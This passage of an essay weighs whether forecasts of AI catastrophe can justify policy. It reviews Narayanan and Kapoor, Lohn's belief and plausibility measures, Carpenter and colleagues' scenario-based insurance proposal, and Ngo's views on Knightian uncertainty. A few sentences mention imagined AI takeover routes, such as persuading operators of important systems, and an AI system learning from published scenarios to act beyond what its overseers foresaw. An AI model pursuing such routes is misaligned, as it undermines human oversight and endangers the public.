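| Let one person's figure justify a public policy | Knight's insurer, who cannot check the manufacturer's estimate |
| Give a single exact figure | Keynes's non-numerical probabilities and later interval probabilities |
| Treat the list of possible catastrophes as complete | The radical uncertainty of Shackle, Kay and King |
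| Change course on the strength of a disputed figure | Bewley's preference for the existing plan |

### Numbers that cannot justify a law

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, July 2024) objects to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because other people can ignore him. But a government that restricts what people may do has to give them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricted open releases of AI models, for example, the people who would lose by it could fairly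 ask where the probability came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, one of which is induction from similar cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. Similar cases are harder to choose in politics. Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have compared AI catastrophe to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Like Knight, they regard the lack of similar cases as a matter of degree.

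Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Together these give a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much weaker than those the astronomers use. Even if it were right, it would not show whether people could control the machine.

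That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who relies on it can ask people to trust his record without explaining his reasoning, but no forecaster has yet shown skill at predicting extinction. Participants in the 2022 tournament did explain their forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor found the explanations speculative rather than based on quantitative models. Some participants thought an AI might take over by persuading the people who operate important systems, while others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the earth alone.

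This is Knight's argument about the insurer, applied to voters. A manufacturer may be right to trust his own estimate, but he can't expect a stranger to pay for it. The argument is strong against an official who cites 10% as if someone had measured it, but weaker as a general rule for governments. A government that raised taxes in 1937 to rearm also made people pay because of a danger whose probability nobody could derive, but it could point to Germany's rearmament and threats. Such reasons can justify a policy without determining a probability, and people who want to restrict AI can offer reasons too.

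Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In AI safety groups, giving a high figure can show commitment. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they raise the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but leave these aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them.

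Their argument about scoring is less convincing. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% suffers an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that someone with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the average,

(0.01% + 1%) / 2 = 0.505%,

as they accept in a footnote. This is fifty times the lower figure and half the higher one, so it may look inflated to someone who thinks in powers of ten. But an insurer with the same two estimates would use the same average to set a fair premium. The score is rewarding her for reporting what Savage's theory would tell her to act on.

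### Advice that still depends on the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Duke and Sunstein (2022), in *Freerolls and binds*, give related advice to policymakers who can't assign probabilities. They borrow the term "freeroll" from poker, where it means a chance to win without a chance to lose. Protecting hospital computers from hackers might be close to a freeroll, since it would be worth the money even if an AI never attacked them.

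A policy that is better at every probability needs no forecast, and Bewley's theory would recommend it for the same reason. The difficulty is with policies that help only if the danger is real. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a restriction on AI would cost 1 unit and halve the chance of one. The restriction is worth its cost if

*p* × 1,000 / 2 > 1, so *p* > 0.2%.

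The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would justify the restriction, as would the median expert's 3%, but a sceptic's 0.01% would not. Under the rule that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible, the restriction fails whatever the evidence is, because its only benefit is to reduce that risk. The same rule would stop a city from building a wall whose only use was to keep out floods.

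Narayanan and Kapoor go further and advise governments not to restrict AI development at all, because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how anyone can be confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable. He also asked whether policies should be helpful when the risk is high, as well as when it is negligible.

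The reply does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor contradict themselves. Keynes thought people could sometimes compare two probabilities without measuring either, so someone might have good grounds to think that restrictions make catastrophe more likely without knowing how likely it is. But those grounds would have to rest on claims about the same poorly understood future. They also matter more to the advice than the unreliability of the forecasts does. If restrictions increased the danger, they would be a bad way to reduce it whether its probability was 0.01% or 10%. If they reduced the danger, the size of the probability would matter a great deal, and the fact that nobody knows that probability would not settle whether to adopt them.

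Their better argument is that a government needs a stronger case for limiting people's freedom than for leaving them free. Criminal courts presume innocence for a similar reason. But this is an argument about liberty and the burden of proof, and a person could accept it while assigning an exact probability to everything. Someone who thinks companies have no right to expose the public to an unknown danger would put the burden on the companies instead, and the lack of a number is no reason to prefer either view.

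Another reader of the essay raised a different problem. We can separate the danger of an asteroid strike from what people do about it, but this is hard with AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster may therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 1% because she expects governments to pass strict laws. Her low figure would then be a bad reason not to pass them, since she might have said 5% if she had expected no laws. The reader concluded that this makes the probabilistic approach useless. But the forecaster could give both figures, 5% without the laws and 1% with them, to show a government how much difference she thinks they would make.

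Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about multiplying a guess by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. This is a good reason not to let a made-up 1% decide the matter. But even if the 1% is a hundred times too high, the expected toll is still 800,000 deaths. Showing that a forecast is exaggerated therefore weakens the case for spending money on the danger but does not necessarily remove it.

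### Belief and plausibility in place of a probability

Others object only to the single figure. *Should you go with your best guess*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it can often be rational to have indeterminate degrees of belief. It also distinguishes degrees of belief from the betting odds a person would accept. On this view, someone who has to act as if the chance were 5% need not believe it is 5%.

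In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking experts how probable an AI catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which he calls her *belief*. Two sides are blank, so up to four could have a star, and its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is her ignorance of the unseen sides. If she assumes that they resemble the sides she has seen, with one star in three, she can give a probability of 1/3.

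Lohn writes such an opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6. Schmeidler's weights for the unknown urn similarly left a share unassigned.

To get a probability from the three numbers, Lohn ignores *I* and calculates

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

He uses the formula to show that two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

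| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% |

Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and differ in what Keynes called the weight of the argument. The first knows the odds as well as someone who has seen every side of a die. The second has hardly any evidence, and what little she has is three to one against catastrophe. A government that heard only "25%" would not know that more research could easily change the second expert's estimate.

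Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Both groups could have had a belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics' *N* was 0.4995 and the worried group's was 0.0015. Lohn doubts that the real groups agreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The worried group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

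The formula gives strange results when ignorance is large. With complete ignorance, *C* and *N* are both zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. If the second expert moves just 0.001 from *N* to *C*, her probability jumps from 25% to 50%. And someone with a *C* of 0.25, an *N* of zero and an *I* of 0.75 gets

0.25 / (0.25 + 0) = 100%,

although she is ignorant about three-quarters of the matter. Lohn uses these three numbers himself, as an example of what an expert might mean by "25%" if she were really reporting her belief.

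Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance effectively amounts to a prior probability of one half. If that means splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the results differ from the formula's. The chance of a star would be 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12 instead of 1/3, and the second expert's probability of catastrophe would be 49.9% instead of 25%. The formula assumes that what a person doesn't know resembles what she does know. That is a bold assumption about a die with half its sides hidden, and a much bolder one for someone who has 0.4% of the evidence. Lohn's two extra questions are useful without the formula, and an analyst who has asked them would do better to report the answers than to convert them back into one number.

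Combining experts causes similar trouble. Suppose that two of them are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%.

If the experts instead assign their remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe only to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and contradict each other to the extent of (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 29%. One standard rule treats the 29% as ignorance and leaves the belief in catastrophe at 3%. Another discards the 29% and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Lohn also describes a method for experts who have read the same articles, which gives a figure between their separate estimates.

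So the same two opening statements can lead to a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's advice to ask experts what they mean, but it also makes his method harder to use than it first appears. He admits that the rules can give paradoxical results, and that belief and plausibility are, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He recommends the two measures mainly because they would make experts state their ignorance openly, and does not claim they would be more accurate.

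They also leave a government to decide how to act. It would treat catastrophe as almost certain if it judged the second expert's opinion by the worst case, and would do nothing if it waited for strong evidence. Lohn expects that high plausibilities might lead to more aggressive policies, although a plausibility of 99.7% may mean only that hardly anyone has found evidence against the danger.

### Catastrophes nobody has thought of

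Lohn's die is known to have six sides, even if three are hidden, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with AI nobody knows how many sides there are. It starts from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on regulation. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein considers a regulator who knows that a policy might have bad outcomes A to E, but knows little or nothing about how probable each is. He writes that his closing paragraphs might be considered a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

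Carpenter and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that regulators have to allow for this kind of uncertainty, and argue that AI presents a worse kind, because a regulator could not even write down A to E. They compare AI with medicine, where a doctor may not know how often a new drug damages the liver but does know what liver damage is and how to test for it. The standard terms, tests and reporting systems used to count the side effects of drugs took more than a century to develop. On this account, whether a harm can be measured depends partly on whether institutions exist to measure it.

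Their proposal builds on American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers detailed stories about attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose. Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to do the same for AI in repeated rounds:

1. The agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
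2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines all these estimates into a total.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Suppose the underwriters think that one imagined disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and would cost $40 billion, and that another has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $300 billion. The expected loss is

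$40 billion / 200 + $300 billion / 1,000 = $500 million a year.

An analyst who relied on past disasters would leave both out unless he happened to think of them. If he had a one-in-four chance of thinking of each, he would on average count only $125 million. Carpenter and colleagues prove more generally that analysts who don't speculate underestimate the expected loss.

However, the proof compares the analyst's estimates with the underwriters', not with the truth. If the underwriters have overestimated the probability of the second disaster tenfold, the true figure is $230 million. The analyst's average is then $105 million too low, while the underwriters' is $270 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could cause false alarms, so they keep the people who write the stories apart from the people who estimate the probabilities. This lets the underwriters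 give a frightening story a very low probability.

The Treasury's exercise is also a limited precedent because it mainly asks insurers about losses. An insurer can look up what it has covered near that corner in Atlanta, but it has no similar records for estimating the probability of the bomb. It is also unclear how to add up the probabilities of different scenarios. If there were a 1% chance of such an attack somewhere in the country, the chance of one at that corner might be 1 in 50,000. A few dozen detailed scenarios would then leave out most of the danger, while broader ones might overlap, so that adding them up would count the same disaster twice.

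Knight's underwriters at Lloyd's could tell from their losses whether their guesses about unique events were any good, a check that underwriters who only judge stories would lack. Carpenter and colleagues report that some firms have begun to enter the AI insurance market. That market could provide such a check for smaller accidents, but it would work less well for catastrophes, because one faulty AI system could harm thousands of customers at once.

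Carpenter and colleagues accept that even after many rounds there would still be disasters nobody had imagined, and they leave these out of the total. Despite their talk of radical uncertainty, they are willing to put a number on any catastrophe that someone can describe, and decline only to put one on AI risk as a whole. If the estimates were sound and the stories did not overlap, the total would be a minimum for the expected loss, and a regulator could use it much as Keynes used limits for probabilities he could not measure. Terrorists might learn from published stories, and so might an AI system trying to do something its overseers had not foreseen, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories private.

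### What a stated number adds

Calling a risk "negligible" or "serious" still requires a judgement of how likely it is, but makes that judgement harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times more than they would expect of an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them.

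Numbers can also show what evidence would change people's minds. Suppose that a sceptic and a worried person are both asked whether AI will help someone black out a national power grid in the next five years:

| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blackout | 1% | 80% |
| Chance of a later catastrophe, as judged today | 0.01% | 10% |
| The same chance if the blackout happens | 0.5% | 12% |
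| The same chance if it does not | 0.005% | 2% |

If the blackout happens, the sceptic should raise their probability of catastrophe fiftyfold, while the worried person should barely change hers. If it doesn't, the worried person should cut hers to a fifth. These changes follow from the rules of probability once both have stated their other probabilities. Either can then find out that the other understood AI better without waiting for a catastrophe. If they said only in words that a blackout would alarm them, they would find it harder to hold each other to it.

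Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones, because people can score them and less depends on them. But a question precise enough to score may not be the one people care about. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

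Giving a probability of AI catastrophe to someone who distrusts all such estimates can prevent a useful conversation. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines one person putting the chance at 90% and another replying that nobody can predict the future that well. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss why the first person expects a catastrophe. Ngo thinks they are following different conventions. The first reports what their own understanding of AI implies, while the second assumes that any figure already allows for the ways that understanding could be wrong.

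Ngo therefore advises people to describe their reasoning, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. If they do give a number, they should explain that it would change if they allowed more for what they might have missed. Some gaps are hard to allow for except through a general adjustment of this kind. Someone who asked two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have compared it with every science then known and would still have left out computer science.

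For people who want to include such gaps, Ngo suggests giving three percentages, one for true, one for false and one for "Knightian uncertainty". This has the same form as Lohn's three numbers. Ngo observes that people often add the third percentage to whichever side does not have the burden of proof. Two people who both answer 30% catastrophe, 20% no catastrophe and 50% uncertain can therefore seem to disagree about AI when they disagree only about the burden of proof. One who thinks that those predicting catastrophe must prove their case might report a 30% chance of catastrophe, while one who thinks AI developers must prove their products safe would report 80%.

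Allowing for one's own mistakes does not always make a catastrophe less likely. As a reader of Ngo's essay pointed out, it depends on what a person would believe if his understanding turned out to be wrong. Suppose that his view of AI implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and that he gives the view a 60% chance of being sound. If he would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, his overall figure is

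(0.6 × 90%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 58%.

If he would otherwise call it an even chance, the figure is 74%. Knight's newcomer needed the same kind of calculation for his factory. Ngo thinks such doubts seldom affect what people should do, because possibilities they can't conceive of give them little guidance. That may be true for a researcher choosing what to work on. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has more reason to care whether the figure is 58% or 5%. If the forecaster shows the whole calculation, the government can ask him to defend the 90%, the 60% and the 10% separately.
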